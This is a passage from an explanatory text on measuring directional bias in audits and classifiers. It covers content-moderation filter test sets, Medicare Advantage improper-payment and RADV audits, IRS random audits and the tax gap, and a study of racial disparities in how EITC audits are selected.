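Part of the gap may arise because the annotators labelled each post assuming that its author belonged to the community, while the basic prompt did not tell the models to assume this. The prompt with definitions did, and with it GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation model and Gemma 2 identified reclaimed use better, but Llama 3 and WildChat did worse. On a real platform, a moderator often can't tell who the author is, so some of the posts that the audit counts as false alarms would be ambiguous even to the annotators.

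A test set can at least report disputed cases separately. Tuzhykov labels a bystander's report of ongoing abuse as harmful because a moderator should see it, though another platform might label it harmless. Across all languages, the filter flagged 95% of perpetrators' messages but only 64% of these reports. Because *SITO* lists the groups separately, a reader who disagrees with the labels can count the reports as harmless. The 64% that the filter flagged then become false alarms, and the rest are no longer misses.

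## Random audits of Medicare payments

Unlike a labelled test set, a random audit of real payments finds errors in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Some of the largest such audits cover Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for elderly or disabled people. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, publishes separate overpayment and underpayment figures for Medicare's private insurance plans and its drug coverage, so anyone can calculate how far the errors in those payments favour one direction over the other.

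### Paying insurers by diagnosis

In traditional Medicare, CMS pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, also called Part C, it pays private insurers a fixed monthly amount for each person they enrol, and the insurers pay for that person's care. Enrolment was 35 million in 2025, according to *Program Integrity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. If CMS paid the same amount for everyone, insurers would profit most by enrolling healthy people, so it pays more for people with costly diagnoses.

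The U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over Medicare audits, gives the example of an 80-year-old man living at home in 2023. His age and sex gave him a factor of 0.556, diabetes without complications added 0.105, and rheumatoid arthritis added 0.421, for a risk score of 1.082. CMS would have paid his insurer 108.2% of the base amount, which is the payment for an average beneficiary. CMS estimates the factors by regression, using the diagnoses and costs of patients in traditional Medicare.

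If the man doesn't have diabetes, the insurer still collects the extra 10.5% of the base amount, because CMS doesn't check diagnoses before it pays. Insurers also have more reason to look for missing diagnoses than for wrong ones. Many use contractors or AI to search patients' records for diagnoses to add. The Justice Department cites a finding by federal inspectors that insurers obtained $2.7 billion in 2017 for diagnoses that came only from such searches and had no link to any treatment. It also cites court cases about "one-way" searches, which added diagnoses but never deleted any. A one-way search biases the results even if everyone involved is careful and honest, because it corrects errors in only one direction.

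### How reviewers check a payment

To estimate error across the whole programme, CMS draws a sample of payments and asks the insurers for the enrollees' medical records. According to GAO, contractors first check that each record is valid, with a signature, a date and an acceptable type of provider. They then check whether the valid records support the diagnoses CMS paid for. A diagnosis fails if the record contradicts it, if the patient no longer has the condition, or if the only source for it is the patient.

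The reference answer is therefore the payment the records support. It can differ from the payment the patient's health would justify, since a patient may have diabetes that no doctor documented properly.

A second reviewer must confirm any finding that a diagnosis is unsupported, and a panel decides cases that a reviewer is unsure about. GAO describes no routine second review of diagnoses that the first reviewer accepts. If this one-sided check affects the estimate, it makes measured overpayments too low.

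### The results for fiscal 2025

The table combines the results of three CMS audits. The *Part C Improper Payment Measure (Part C IPM)* and the *Part D Improper Payment Measure (Part D IPM)*, which covers the drug programme, examine payments made in 2023. The figures for traditional Medicare come from *Comprehensive Error Rate Testing (CERT)* and cover July 2023 to June 2024.

| Programme | Overpayments | Underpayments | Gross error | Net error |
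|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | $21.43 billion | $2.23 billion | $23.67 billion (6.09%) | $19.20 billion (4.94%) |
| Drug programme | $3.70 billion | $0.52 billion | $4.23 billion (4.00%) | $3.18 billion (3.01%) |
| Traditional Medicare | Not given | Not given | $28.83 billion (6.55%) | Not given |

In Medicare Advantage, overpayments made up about 91% of gross error, and net overpayments were nearly five cents on every dollar that CMS paid. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, cites a combined total of $56.7 billion in improper payments for the three programmes. That total includes at least $2.75 billion of underpayments, which are added to the overpayments even though they are not losses to Medicare.

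For traditional Medicare, reviewers examine a stratified random sample of claims. Error rates ranged from 3.15% for most hospital inpatient stays to 24.12% for medical equipment and supplies. CMS's headline results don't separate overpayments from underpayments, so traditional Medicare's gross error of 6.55% could mean a net error anywhere from 6.55% overpaid to 6.55% underpaid. Its gross error is slightly higher than Medicare Advantage's, but these figures can't show which program has the larger net error.

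The legal test for improper payments also doesn't distinguish overpayments from underpayments. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2025 Improper Payments Fact Sheet* (2026) notes that traditional Medicare has stayed below the 10% compliance threshold for nine consecutive years. The threshold applies to gross error, so a programme could overpay by 9.9% of its spending, with no underpayments, and still comply. For Medicare Advantage, that would be about $38 billion a year. A programme that overpaid by 5.5% and underpaid by 5.5% would fail, although its net error would be zero.

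### When missing paperwork counts as an overpayment

If an insurer can't produce adequate records for a payment, CMS records an overpayment, although the payment may have been correct. This rule has little effect on the Medicare Advantage results, where missing or insufficient documentation accounts for only $0.87 billion in overpayments. Treating all those payments as correct would lower net error from 4.94% to 4.7%.

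The same convention determines whether the drug programme shows a net overpayment or a net underpayment. Reviewers compare the drug and price on the payment record with the prescription and other documents. Missing or invalid documents account for overpayments worth 3.22% of spending. Where reviewers had the documents and found the wrong drug or price, overpayments came to 0.28% of spending and underpayments to 0.50%. If every undocumented payment had been correct, the programme would have underpaid by a net 0.22%, or about $230 million, instead of overpaying by $3.18 billion.

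That is an extreme assumption. The programme would still lean towards overpayment if more than about 7% of the undocumented money was overpaid and none was underpaid. The small gap between 0.28% and 0.50% could also be due to sampling. CMS gives a 95% interval of 3.57% to 4.46% for the drug programme's gross error, but none for its net error. Even so, the evidence for a lean is much weaker in the drug programme than in Medicare Advantage, where reviewers mostly had the records and found they didn't support the diagnosis.

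### When newly found diagnoses stopped counting

Reviewers sometimes find a condition in a patient's record that the insurer could have reported but didn't. CMS used to count the missed payment as an underpayment, but it stopped including these additional diagnoses starting with payment year 2020, which it reported in fiscal 2022. The dollar amounts and the gross and net rates below come from CMS's *Medicare Part C Improper Payment Measurement (IPM)*.

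| Fiscal year | Overpayments | Underpayments | Gross error | Net error | Net dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.60% | 3.30% | 7.87% | 1.33% | $2.83 billion |
| 2020 | 3.67% | 3.11% | 6.78% | 0.55% | $1.33 billion |
| 2021 | 6.73% | 3.55% | 10.28% | 3.18% | $7.18 billion |
| 2022 | 4.93% | 0.49% | 5.42% | 4.44% | $11.43 billion |
| 2023 | 5.32% | 0.69% | 6.01% | 4.62% | $12.75 billion |
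| 2024 | 5.06% | 0.55% | 5.61% | 4.51% | $15.34 billion |
| 2025 | 5.51% | 0.57% | 6.09% | 4.94% | $19.20 billion |

Between fiscal 2021 and 2022, gross error roughly halved while net error rose. Someone who followed only the headline rate would have seen a large improvement, from above the 10% threshold to well below it.

Leaving out an underpayment lowers gross error and raises net error by the same amount. If overpayments had stayed at 6.73%, the drop in reported underpayments alone would have cut gross error to 7.22% and raised net error to 6.24%. Reported overpayments also fell by 1.8 percentage points, which brought gross error down to 5.42% and net error to 4.44%. The new treatment of additional diagnoses doesn't explain the fall in overpayments, which could reflect other changes in method, sampling error or fewer unsupported diagnoses.

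CMS warns against comparing the years before and after the change, because the reference answer is different. For example, the 80-year-old man with a risk score of 1.082 might have records that support the arthritis but not the diabetes, and that also show an unreported condition with a factor of 0.200. Under the old rule, the correct score is 0.556 + 0.421 + 0.200 = 1.177, so the signed error is −0.095 and Medicare underpaid. Under the new rule, the unreported condition doesn't count, so the correct score is 0.977, the signed error is +0.105, and Medicare overpaid.

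The old rule comes closer to measuring whether Medicare paid too much, given how ill its patients were according to their records. The new rule measures how much insurers collected for diagnoses they couldn't support, with little credit for conditions they failed to report. There is a reasonable case for the new rule, because insurers can add and correct diagnoses until a final deadline and have a strong incentive to do so. But the net error under this rule can't be used to estimate what Medicare would have paid if every record had been coded completely.

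This choice can greatly change the net error. In fiscal 2020, under the old rule, Medicare Advantage had $16.27 billion of gross error but only $1.33 billion of net error, so overpayments and underpayments looked almost balanced. If reported underpayments had been 0.49% that year, as they were in fiscal 2022, the same overpayments would have produced a net error of about 3.2%, or $7.6 billion.

Comparisons among the later years are safer, though still imperfect. CMS treats results from fiscal 2022 onwards as comparable, while GAO notes that CMS set its baseline in fiscal 2023. The population also changed from fiscal 2024, when the calculation included patients with kidney failure and the sample no longer excluded hospice patients.

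### Auditing a single insurer's contract

The national measure estimates error for the whole programme. To recover money, CMS audits individual contracts with insurers through Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV). For many years it reclaimed only the overpayments it found for the sampled enrollees, so the amounts were small. In 2010 it proposed extrapolating the error found in a sample to the entire contract.

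Suppose a contract covers 50,000 people. Auditors check 200 of them, chosen at random, and find an average net overpayment of $500, with a standard deviation of $2,500. Without extrapolation, CMS would recover $100,000. Extrapolating to the whole contract gives an estimated overpayment of $25 million, with a 95% confidence interval of about $8 million to $42 million. With the same average and standard deviation, a sample of 35 would give $500 plus or minus about $830 per person, which is too imprecise to establish whether the contract was overpaid or underpaid overall.

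These figures assume a random sample of everyone in the contract, which CMS's recent audits don't use. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026) describes the design for payment year 2020. CMS uses two predictive models to find the enrollees whose risk scores an audit is likely to reduce the most. To be eligible for the sample, a person must rank in the top quarter of eligible enrollees across the programme on at least one model. The cutoff for payment years 2018 and 2019 was the top tenth. CMS then samples 35, 50, 100 or 200 people per contract, depending on how many of its enrollees qualify.

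As with other targeted reviews, the average error in the sample overstates the average for the whole contract. Suppose a quarter of the 50,000 enrollees qualify, with an average overpayment of $1,400, and the rest average $200. Multiplying $1,400 by the 12,500 people who qualify gives a valid estimate of $17.5 million for that group. Multiplying it by all 50,000 enrollees would give $70 million, when the true total is $25 million.

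### The dispute over the adjuster

Insurers object to extrapolation because they believe the payment rates already allow for some unsupported diagnoses. CMS calculates its rates from claims in traditional Medicare, and it hasn't checked most of the diagnoses on those claims against medical records. If some patients with a diabetes code don't have diabetes, they lower the average cost of patients with the code, and the rate for diabetes comes out too low.

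Suppose diabetes adds $2,000 a year to a patient's costs, but 10% of the diabetes codes in traditional Medicare belong to people without the disease. The regression would then put the extra cost at $1,800 per code. An insurer with 1,000 diabetes codes and the same 10% error rate would receive $1.8 million, which equals the extra cost of its 900 real diabetics, so the errors cancel out. If an audit then took back the payments for the 100 unsupported codes, the insurer would keep $1.62 million, $180,000 less than those patients' extra costs.

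The insurers' proposed remedy is the fee-for-service adjuster, named after traditional Medicare, which pays a fee for each service. Avalere Health's *Overview and Implications of CMS's Proposed Changes to MA RADV* describes it as a permitted level of error, above which CMS would recover payments. In the example, an insurer with 15% unsupported codes would repay only the 5% above the permitted 10%, or $90,000 instead of $270,000. Its true overpayment would be $100,000, because it received $1.8 million for 850 diabetics who cost $1.7 million.

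CMS accepted the idea in 2012, on the grounds that audits relied on medical records while the payment model relied on claims. In 2018 it proposed to drop the adjuster, and in 2023 it issued a final rule without one. The Justice Department's brief sets out several reasons that CMS has given:

- A CMS study concluded that errors in traditional Medicare's claims have no systematic effect on risk scores or on payments to insurers. Critics attacked the study and some produced counter-studies, and the 2023 rule didn't rely on it.
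- An insurer isn't entitled to any payment for a diagnosis that the records don't support. The law requires payments to be "actuarially equivalent" to the expected cost of the same people in traditional Medicare, but CMS argues that this governs how it sets payments, not what insurers must refund.
- An adjuster used only in audits would compensate audited insurers for low rates and leave the others with nothing.
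- Congress requires CMS to cut Medicare Advantage risk scores by at least 5.9% because of differences in coding between its insurers and traditional Medicare. CMS considers it unreasonable to read the same law as requiring it to reduce audit recoveries.

The second argument has some support in the courts. In 2021 a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim by UnitedHealthcare about a different refund rule. The court found no evidence of a systemic skew in the traditional Medicare data and called the insurer's premise "implausible".

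The fourth argument is statistically weaker. Medicare Advantage insurers tend to record more diagnoses than traditional Medicare would for similar patients, a tendency called coding intensity. The 5.9% cut offsets that, while the adjuster would offset faulty diagnoses in the data used to set the rates. Both problems could exist at once, and correcting one wouldn't correct the other.

The legal arguments also don't establish how much Medicare overpays relative to the cost of care. If the insurers are right about the rates, the reference answer in an audit is too low, and part of the measured lean comes from that error. How large that part is depends on how many diagnoses in traditional Medicare lack support. The 6.55% error rate for traditional Medicare doesn't measure this, because it reflects whether CMS paid claims properly, not whether the records support every diagnosis on them.

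### The 2025 ruling and its aftermath

Humana, a large insurer, sued over the 2023 rule. On 25 September 2025, Judge Reed O'Connor of the federal district court in northern Texas vacated the rule, so it no longer has legal force. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) explains that the ruling concerned procedure. In 2018, CMS had defended dropping the adjuster with its study and the argument about fairness between insurers. In the judge's view, CMS had replaced these by 2023 with new legal arguments that the public had no fair chance to comment on, which he called a "surprise switcheroo". He didn't decide whether CMS needs an adjuster or whether it may extrapolate.

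At the time of the ruling, CMS had never used extrapolation to calculate an overpayment in one of these audits, according to *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* by WilmerHale, a law firm that represents insurers. The government appealed in November 2025. It argues that the notice requirement applies to a rule's provisions, not the agency's reasons for them, and that CMS had proposed from the start to drop the adjuster. In a brief opposing the appeal, America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the insurers' trade association, argues that leaving out the adjuster violates sound actuarial practice. Crowell & Moring reported in March 2026 that CMS had designed the audits for payment year 2020 to allow extrapolation but hadn't decided whether to use it.

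In July 2026, GAO criticised CMS's slow progress with the audits. In May 2025 CMS had announced that it would finish the audits for payment years 2018 to 2024 by early 2026. By December 2025 it had adopted a new schedule, under which it wouldn't begin the audits for payment year 2022 until January 2027. GAO found no detailed plan for speeding them up and recommended that CMS write one. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

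GAO also noted that the improper payment rate had stayed at around 6% since fiscal 2023, which it took as a sign that CMS's corrective actions weren't working. It found that CMS used no other measure of the actions' progress. The rate measures gross error, which has moved closely with net error since CMS changed how it counts underpayments, but only because reported underpayments have stayed small. Another change in what counts as an underpayment could make the two diverge again.

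CMS proposed new audit rules on 16 November 2026 as part of a larger package. The agency estimates that the package would save $90 billion over ten years, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). CMS expects the audit changes to recover an average of about $9 billion for each payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). That is a little under half of the net overpayment CMS estimated for 2023. The proposal isn't final, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

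## Random audits of tax returns

Medicare's headline error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together, which hides their direction. The tax gap, the best-known measure of errors in US tax payments, subtracts one from the other. Its estimate for individual income tax relies on random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The decision here is the amount of tax reported on a filed return. Taxpayers calculate it themselves, usually with a preparer or software, and the IRS accepts most returns without an audit. The signed error is the tax reported minus the tax an examiner finds was due, so it's negative when someone reports too little.

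### Operational and research audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides IRS audits into two groups. The IRS uses the first group, operational audits, to look for suspected errors. It selects returns using simple rules, examiners' judgment or risk scores from a model, and keeps the details of these methods confidential so that taxpayers can't work around them. It carried out 780,627 operational audits for tax year 2014, covering 0.53% of returns. It conducts about 70% of all audits by mail, and these usually concern only a few items.

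The National Research Program (NRP) audits a stratified random sample of individual returns, checking each one almost line by line. These research audits made up about 2% of audited returns for 2014.

Operational audits can't measure directional bias across all returns, however many the IRS completes, because they reveal errors only in the returns it selects (the selective labels problem). They are especially likely to miss overstated tax, because the IRS has little reason to audit a return on which someone paid too much. Mail audit results can also mislead, because the IRS generally disallows a disputed item if the taxpayer doesn't reply by the deadline, much as Medicare's reviewers count a missing record as an overpayment. Random selection gives correct and overpaid returns a chance of being audited, and checking the whole return can find errors in either direction.

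### How the tax gap nets errors

GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024) uses NRP audits for 2014 and 2015 to show errors in both directions among sole proprietors, people who run an unincorporated business alone. About 21.5 million people reported this kind of income. Examiners found that 28% had reported it correctly, 65% had understated it by an average of about $13,600, and 7.5% had overstated it by an average of about $3,600.

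Multiplying each share by its average gives a net error of about −$8,540 of income per sole proprietor and a gross error of about $9,080. Overstatements account for one error in ten but only 3% of the dollars. The averages have margins of error of up to 28%, far too small to put the direction of the net error in doubt.

The IRS nets tax in the same way, subtracting overstated tax from understated tax in both its "gross tax gap" and its "net tax gap." The gross tax gap is the tax that people and businesses didn't pay voluntarily and on time, and the net tax gap is what remains unpaid after late payments and enforcement. For 2014 to 2016, these averaged $496 billion and $428 billion a year.

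The random audits supply only part of the total. They are the basis for the estimate that people understated their individual income tax by $278 billion on timely returns, and for the self-employment tax estimate. A sample of filed returns can't include people who never filed, and it doesn't measure tax that people reported correctly but didn't pay, so the IRS uses other data for both.

The errors that make up the $278 billion don't all go in the same direction. Sole proprietors' income contributes $80 billion, but adjustments to income contribute −$5 billion, because errors in that category made tax too high on balance. The size of the bias depends heavily on whether anyone else reports the income to the IRS. Net misreporting is about 1% for income such as wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, and about 55% for income with little or no outside reporting.

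Bias is harder to measure by income group, because errors in reported income can put people in the wrong group. If analysts group people by reported income, someone who hides a large income counts as poor. Of the roughly 1.9 million people who reported losses or no income, examiners moved about 37% into a higher income category, in a few cases above $2 million.

### Tax that examiners don't find

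Examiners miss some unreported income, and some examiners miss more than others. The IRS adjusts for this with a method called detection controlled estimation. It compares examiners' results, allowing for differences between the returns, and estimates what a hypothetical best examiner would have found on every return. The method generally needs each examiner to have audited at least 15 returns with the same type of income.

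Suppose two examiners audit comparable groups of self-employed people, and one finds $1,000 of unreported tax per return while the other finds $500. The method would take the examiner who found more as the standard and raise the other's results towards $1,000. Comparing the two can't reveal a bias they share, such as both missing a further $500 per return. If $200 of the first examiner's $1,000 is a mistake, the adjustment may also spread that mistake to returns where nobody made it.

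The adjustment raised the estimate of understated individual income tax from $145 billion to $278 billion, and the part due to sole proprietors from $34 billion to $80 billion. The errors examiners found already made the direction of the bias clear, but nearly half its estimated size comes from the adjustment. GAO criticised the IRS for not studying why examiners miss so much, or whether the method exaggerates how much they miss. IRS officials acknowledged that the estimate could be too high or too low, and said they can't test it by auditing the same taxpayer twice.

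One IRS pilot suggests that the adjustment misses some errors. Two groups of examiners independently looked for likely problems on returns with positive income above $30 million. The specialists in very wealthy taxpayers generally identified different problems than the examiners who carry out NRP audits. In July 2025 the IRS told GAO that it was developing a new method with an outside group and planned to use it in a tax-gap publication due in summer 2026.

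### The latest figures and a smaller random sample

The most recent official figures date from October 2024, when the IRS projected a gross tax gap of $696 billion for tax year 2022. The IRS expected late payments and enforcement to bring in $90 billion of this, leaving a net gap of $606 billion. An update was due in autumn 2025. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* reports that the agency's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the estimates are and is reviewing how much of the gap is "addressable". GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026), published in September, still used 2022, the latest year with an estimate of total tax owed. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported that the update was still missing.

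The IRS based its 2022 projection partly on random audits of returns for 2014 to 2016, which it adjusted to match later filing patterns. According to GAO, the IRS generally assumed in its projections for 2020 and 2021 that compliance rates hadn't changed. The steady voluntary compliance rate of about 85% in these projections is therefore largely an assumption and can't show whether taxpayers' errors have grown since 2016.

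Estimates from more recent audits will be less precise because the IRS has cut the random sample. GAO lists the approximate number of returns for each year.

| Tax year | NRP returns per year | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 45,000 | Traditional random sample |
| 2007–2014 | 12,500–14,200 | Traditional random sample |
| 2015 | 14,200 | Traditional random sample |
| 2016 | 3,400 | Cut to returns needed for improper-payment estimates |
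| 2017–2018 | 4,000 | New sample design |
| 2019 | 8,000 | Half traditional, half with AI models |
| 2020 | 1,500 | AI models only |
| 2021 | 4,000 | AI models only |

Under the new process, machine-learning models score every return for its risk of error and the likely change in tax. The 4,000 returns for 2021 came from two samples. For the first, the IRS grouped returns by how much an audit might reveal about new or rarely seen errors, then drew at random from each group, for a total of 1,500 returns. Every return had a chance of selection, so with the right weights this sample can represent the whole population. For the second, the IRS selected 2,500 returns on which an audit was likely to change the tax by a large amount. On its own, the second sample has the same limitation as an operational audit.

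The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample of 1,500 returns has a margin about three times as wide as a sample of 14,200, unless better strata make up the difference. Smaller samples also leave fewer examiners with the 15 similar returns needed to adjust for undetected income. The IRS is exploring ways to add data from operational audits, but this would bring selective labels back into the estimate unless the IRS can account for how it chose those returns.

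IRS officials told GAO that they expected to keep the sample at 4,000 returns a year. By August 2025 the agency had documented most of how the selection models work, but competing priorities had led it to pause work on a procedure for validating them. CFO Brew, citing the Treasury's tax inspectorate, reports that the agency's examination and collection staff fell from 27,217 in fiscal 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026. The IRS adopted its 2017 sample design partly because of earlier losses of examiners.

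### Estimating audit rates by race when race is unknown

Random audits measure taxpayers' errors, but they can also be used to test how the IRS chooses returns for operational audits. Elzayn and colleagues did this for Black and non-Black taxpayers in a study published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025. Treasury economists and Stanford University researchers worked together on it after a 2021 presidential order required federal agencies to assess racial equity (Stanford HAI, 2023). The study covers about 148 million returns and 780,000 operational audits for tax year 2014, plus 71,878 random audits for 2010 to 2014.

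The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated the probability that each filer was Black from the filer's first name, surname and census block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. Mortgage applications and census data show how common each name is among Black people and among others, and the racial make-up of each area. The researchers combined this evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose 12% of taxpayers are Black, which is odds of 0.136. If a filer's first name is three times as common among Black people as among others, the surname twice as common and the neighbourhood four times as common, the odds become 0.136 × 3 × 2 × 4 ≈ 3.3, a probability of 77%.

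Multiplying this way assumes that names and location are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably not strictly true. The probabilities still matched self-reported race reasonably well in North Carolina, where the researchers linked about 2.5 million taxpayers to voter records.

Estimated probabilities that taxpayers are Black can be right on average and still produce a misleading gap in audit rates between Black and non-Black taxpayers. The study therefore calculates the gap in two ways that tend to err in opposite directions. The first is a weighted average, which counts someone with a 77% probability of being Black as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer and 0.23 of a non-Black one. The second is a regression of audits on the probability, whose slope estimates how much the audit rate would rise as the probability goes from zero to one.

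An example with two neighbourhoods of equal size shows why the errors differ. Suppose the first is 80% Black and the second 20%, and names provide no further information about race. The IRS audits 3.3% of Black taxpayers and 1.3% of others in the first neighbourhood, and 3% and 1% in the second, perhaps because incomes differ. The true racial gap in audit rates across both neighbourhoods is 2.18 percentage points.

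A researcher who doesn't know taxpayers' race observes only the total audit rates, 2.9% in the first neighbourhood and 1.4% in the second. The weighted average gives 2.6% for Black taxpayers (0.8 × 2.9 + 0.2 × 1.4) and 1.7% for others. This 0.9-point gap understates the true gap because each neighbourhood's rate mixes both groups. The regression divides the 1.5-point difference in audit rates by the 0.6 difference in probability and gives a gap of 2.5 points, which overstates it because the regression attributes the neighbourhood's own effect to race.

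In general, where Y is 1 for an audited return, B is 1 for a Black taxpayer and b is the estimated probability:

weighted-average gap = true gap − E[Cov(Y, B | b)] / Var(B)

regression gap = true gap + E[Cov(Y, b | B)] / Var(b)

The true gap lies between the two estimates if both covariances are positive. The first is positive if, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is positive if, among people of the same race, it audits those with higher estimated probabilities more often. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, for all taxpayers and for those claiming the tax credit that mattered most. Matches with voter records in six other states gave similar results.

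### What the study found

The weighted average gives an audit rate of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The regression gives a ratio of 4.7. The estimates for 2010, 2012, 2016 and 2018 are similar.

Most of the gap comes from people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The credit is refundable, so the government pays out any amount that exceeds the tax owed. In 2014 the maximum credit was $6,143, for a taxpayer with three or more children.

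| Taxpayers | Overall audit rate | Gap between Black and other taxpayers (points) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.53% | 0.81–1.34 |
| EITC claimants | 1.45% | 1.95–2.89 |
| Everyone else | 0.31% | 0.10–0.18 |

Black taxpayers claim the credit more often, and the IRS audits claimants more than four times as often as other people. But in the paper's main breakdown, this explains only about a fifth of the overall gap, while differences among claimants explain 70% to 73%. Other reasonable breakdowns put the claimants' share between 32% and 83%. For people who don't claim the credit, the North Carolina data don't confirm that the upper estimate is a true upper bound. Nearly all the disparity arises in mail audits, and it's widest among unmarried men with dependants, at more than four percentage points.

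The IRS doesn't use race to select returns. Its main programme for EITC audits, the Dependent Database, selects returns automatically, without human review. Elzayn and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap among claimants doesn't come from treating otherwise identical returns differently.

Differences in how much tax people fail to report don't explain it either. To compare people who understated their tax by similar amounts, the researchers used Bayes' rule again:

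Pr(audited | race, amount) = Pr(amount | audited, race) × Pr(audited | race) / Pr(amount | race)

The first term on the right comes from operational audits and the second from the estimated audit rates. The last term describes all claimants of a given race, including those the IRS would never have chosen, so it has to come from random audits. Black claimants tended to understate their tax by larger amounts, but within every band of understated tax, the IRS audited them more often than other claimants.

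### Changing what the selection rule looks for

To find the source of the gap, Elzayn and colleagues simulated other ways of choosing EITC returns. They treated the randomly audited returns as the whole population, ranked them by each rule and selected from the top until they reached the actual audit rate of 1.45%. Examiners had already checked all these returns, so the researchers knew what each simulated audit would have found.

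Two rules ranked returns by total understated tax, and two by overclaimed refundable credits. In each pair, one rule used the amount that examiners had found, as if it were known in advance. The other used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the amount from data available before an audit.

| Selection rule | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average understated tax found | Returns with understated business income |
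|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection in 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | Not given | Not given |
| Overclaimed credits, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 | 31% |
| Overclaimed credits, perfect foresight | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 | 27% |
| Total understated tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 | 84% |
| Total understated tax, perfect foresight | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 | 86% |

Audit rules that target overclaimed credits select Black claimants about twice as often as other claimants, or more, but rules that target total understated tax select them less than half as often.

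The reversal occurs because the two targets pick out different mistakes. Large credit overclaims often involve a child whom the taxpayer wasn't entitled to claim. The random audits found such errors on about 27% of Black claimants' returns and 16% of other claimants' returns. The researchers suggest that family structure contributes to this gap, since the rules prevent people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support the child.

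The people who understate their tax by the largest amounts hide so much business income that they appear poor enough for the credit, and they are disproportionately non-Black. About 1% of Black claimants and 2% of others were among the top tenth of claimants who understated business income. The maximum credit limits how much a person can overclaim, but there is no limit on how much income can go unreported, so these returns rank highest when the rule counts all unpaid tax.

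A model can therefore predict its target well and still be biased in one direction because of the target its designers chose. The two rules with perfect foresight would each score 100% in a test of whether they had found the largest amounts of their own target, yet their racial gaps have opposite signs.

Whether either rule has a directional bias depends on the reference answer. If the IRS should audit the returns with the most understated tax, the credit rule with perfect foresight audits Black claimants at a rate 1.57 percentage points too high and other claimants at a rate 0.40 points too low. The bias between groups is therefore 1.97 points, although the overall bias is zero because both rules audit the same share of returns. If the IRS should instead audit the largest credit overclaims, the same rule has no bias.

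Several findings suggest that the IRS was looking for overclaimed credits. Public documents describe the Dependent Database as a tool for identifying people who don't qualify for refundable credits. The simulated model that predicted overclaims produced a gap close to the actual one. Operational audits also tracked that model's predictions much more closely than predictions of total understated tax.

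The choice of target explains only part of the actual gap, which was 1.96 points, compared with 1.08 points for the credit rule with perfect foresight. Elzayn and colleagues attribute part of the difference to prediction errors that vary by race. For instance, the IRS uses birth records to check claims for children, and the father's details were more often missing for children on Black taxpayers' returns. The researchers found suggestive evidence that changing the model's inputs could narrow the gap without greatly reducing the overclaims the model detects.

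### Cost and the choice of target

Audits aimed at total understated tax would each find more money, but they would also cost more. Examiners' time costs about $370 for an EITC return with substantial business income and $23 for other EITC returns. If the number of audits stayed the same, switching to this target would raise the share of audited returns with substantial business income from 3% to 93%. Elzayn and colleagues calculate that the extra tax found would far exceed the extra cost.

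That result depends on a larger budget. On these figures, the average audit would cost about $345, up from $33 before the switch, so the same spending would pay for only a tenth as many audits. Each would have to find about $60,000 to match the total found by the cheaper audits under the predicted-credit rule. The researchers acknowledge that the IRS would probably have to audit fewer EITC returns in the short term. The agency could reduce the cost by checking more business deductions by mail. They cite a 2023 letter from the IRS commissioner to Senator Ron Wyden about audit disparities and report that the agency planned to study this option.

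These figures leave out the burdens that cheap audits place on taxpayers. When the IRS checks a claim before paying it, it usually freezes the refund, and someone who doesn't reply to its letter may still have been eligible. Black taxpayers are less likely to reply, so a selection rule that favors quick disallowances could widen the gap.

*A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution* (Boning, Hendren and colleagues, 2025) looks beyond EITC returns and estimates that an extra dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 from people in the top tenth by income, compared with $5 from people with below-median incomes. This favours moving some audits up the income scale if the aim is revenue, though the IRS may have other aims, such as keeping improper credit payments down. Congress requires the agency to measure those payments with random audits, but it doesn't require it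 to put credit overclaims ahead of other unpaid tax.

### Limits of the study and changes since

The researchers saw information about how the IRS selects returns but couldn't publish much of it, so outsiders can't check how closely their simulated rules match the real ones. The simulations also count only what NRP examiners found. If those examiners missed more for one racial group than the other, the comparison would be inaccurate. Earlier work suggests, though, that such omissions are mostly a problem at very high incomes.

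The simulated rules also select very few returns. The NRP used to audit more than 2,500 EITC returns a year, so five years of data would contain at least 12,500. A 1.45% audit rate selects only about 180 of these before weighting. Since the redesign, the NRP has covered fewer than 500 EITC returns a year, so repeating the exercise with five years of the new data would yield only about 36 selected returns.

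TIGTA (2025), the Treasury's tax inspectorate, reports that the IRS now selects returns using AI models trained on current return data instead of past examination results. TIGTA recommends using examination results to monitor and improve the models. Results from operational audits alone would again suffer from selective labels.

The IRS also began 30% fewer audits of individual returns in fiscal 2025 than the year before. A general cut like that would not change the ratio of Black taxpayers' audit rate to other taxpayers' rate, while a cut concentrated on EITC mail audits could lower it. In September 2026, Hood reported in *IRS tax audits hit the richest — and the poorest* that middle-income taxpayers were still the least likely to be audited.

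## Paired inputs that differ in one attribute

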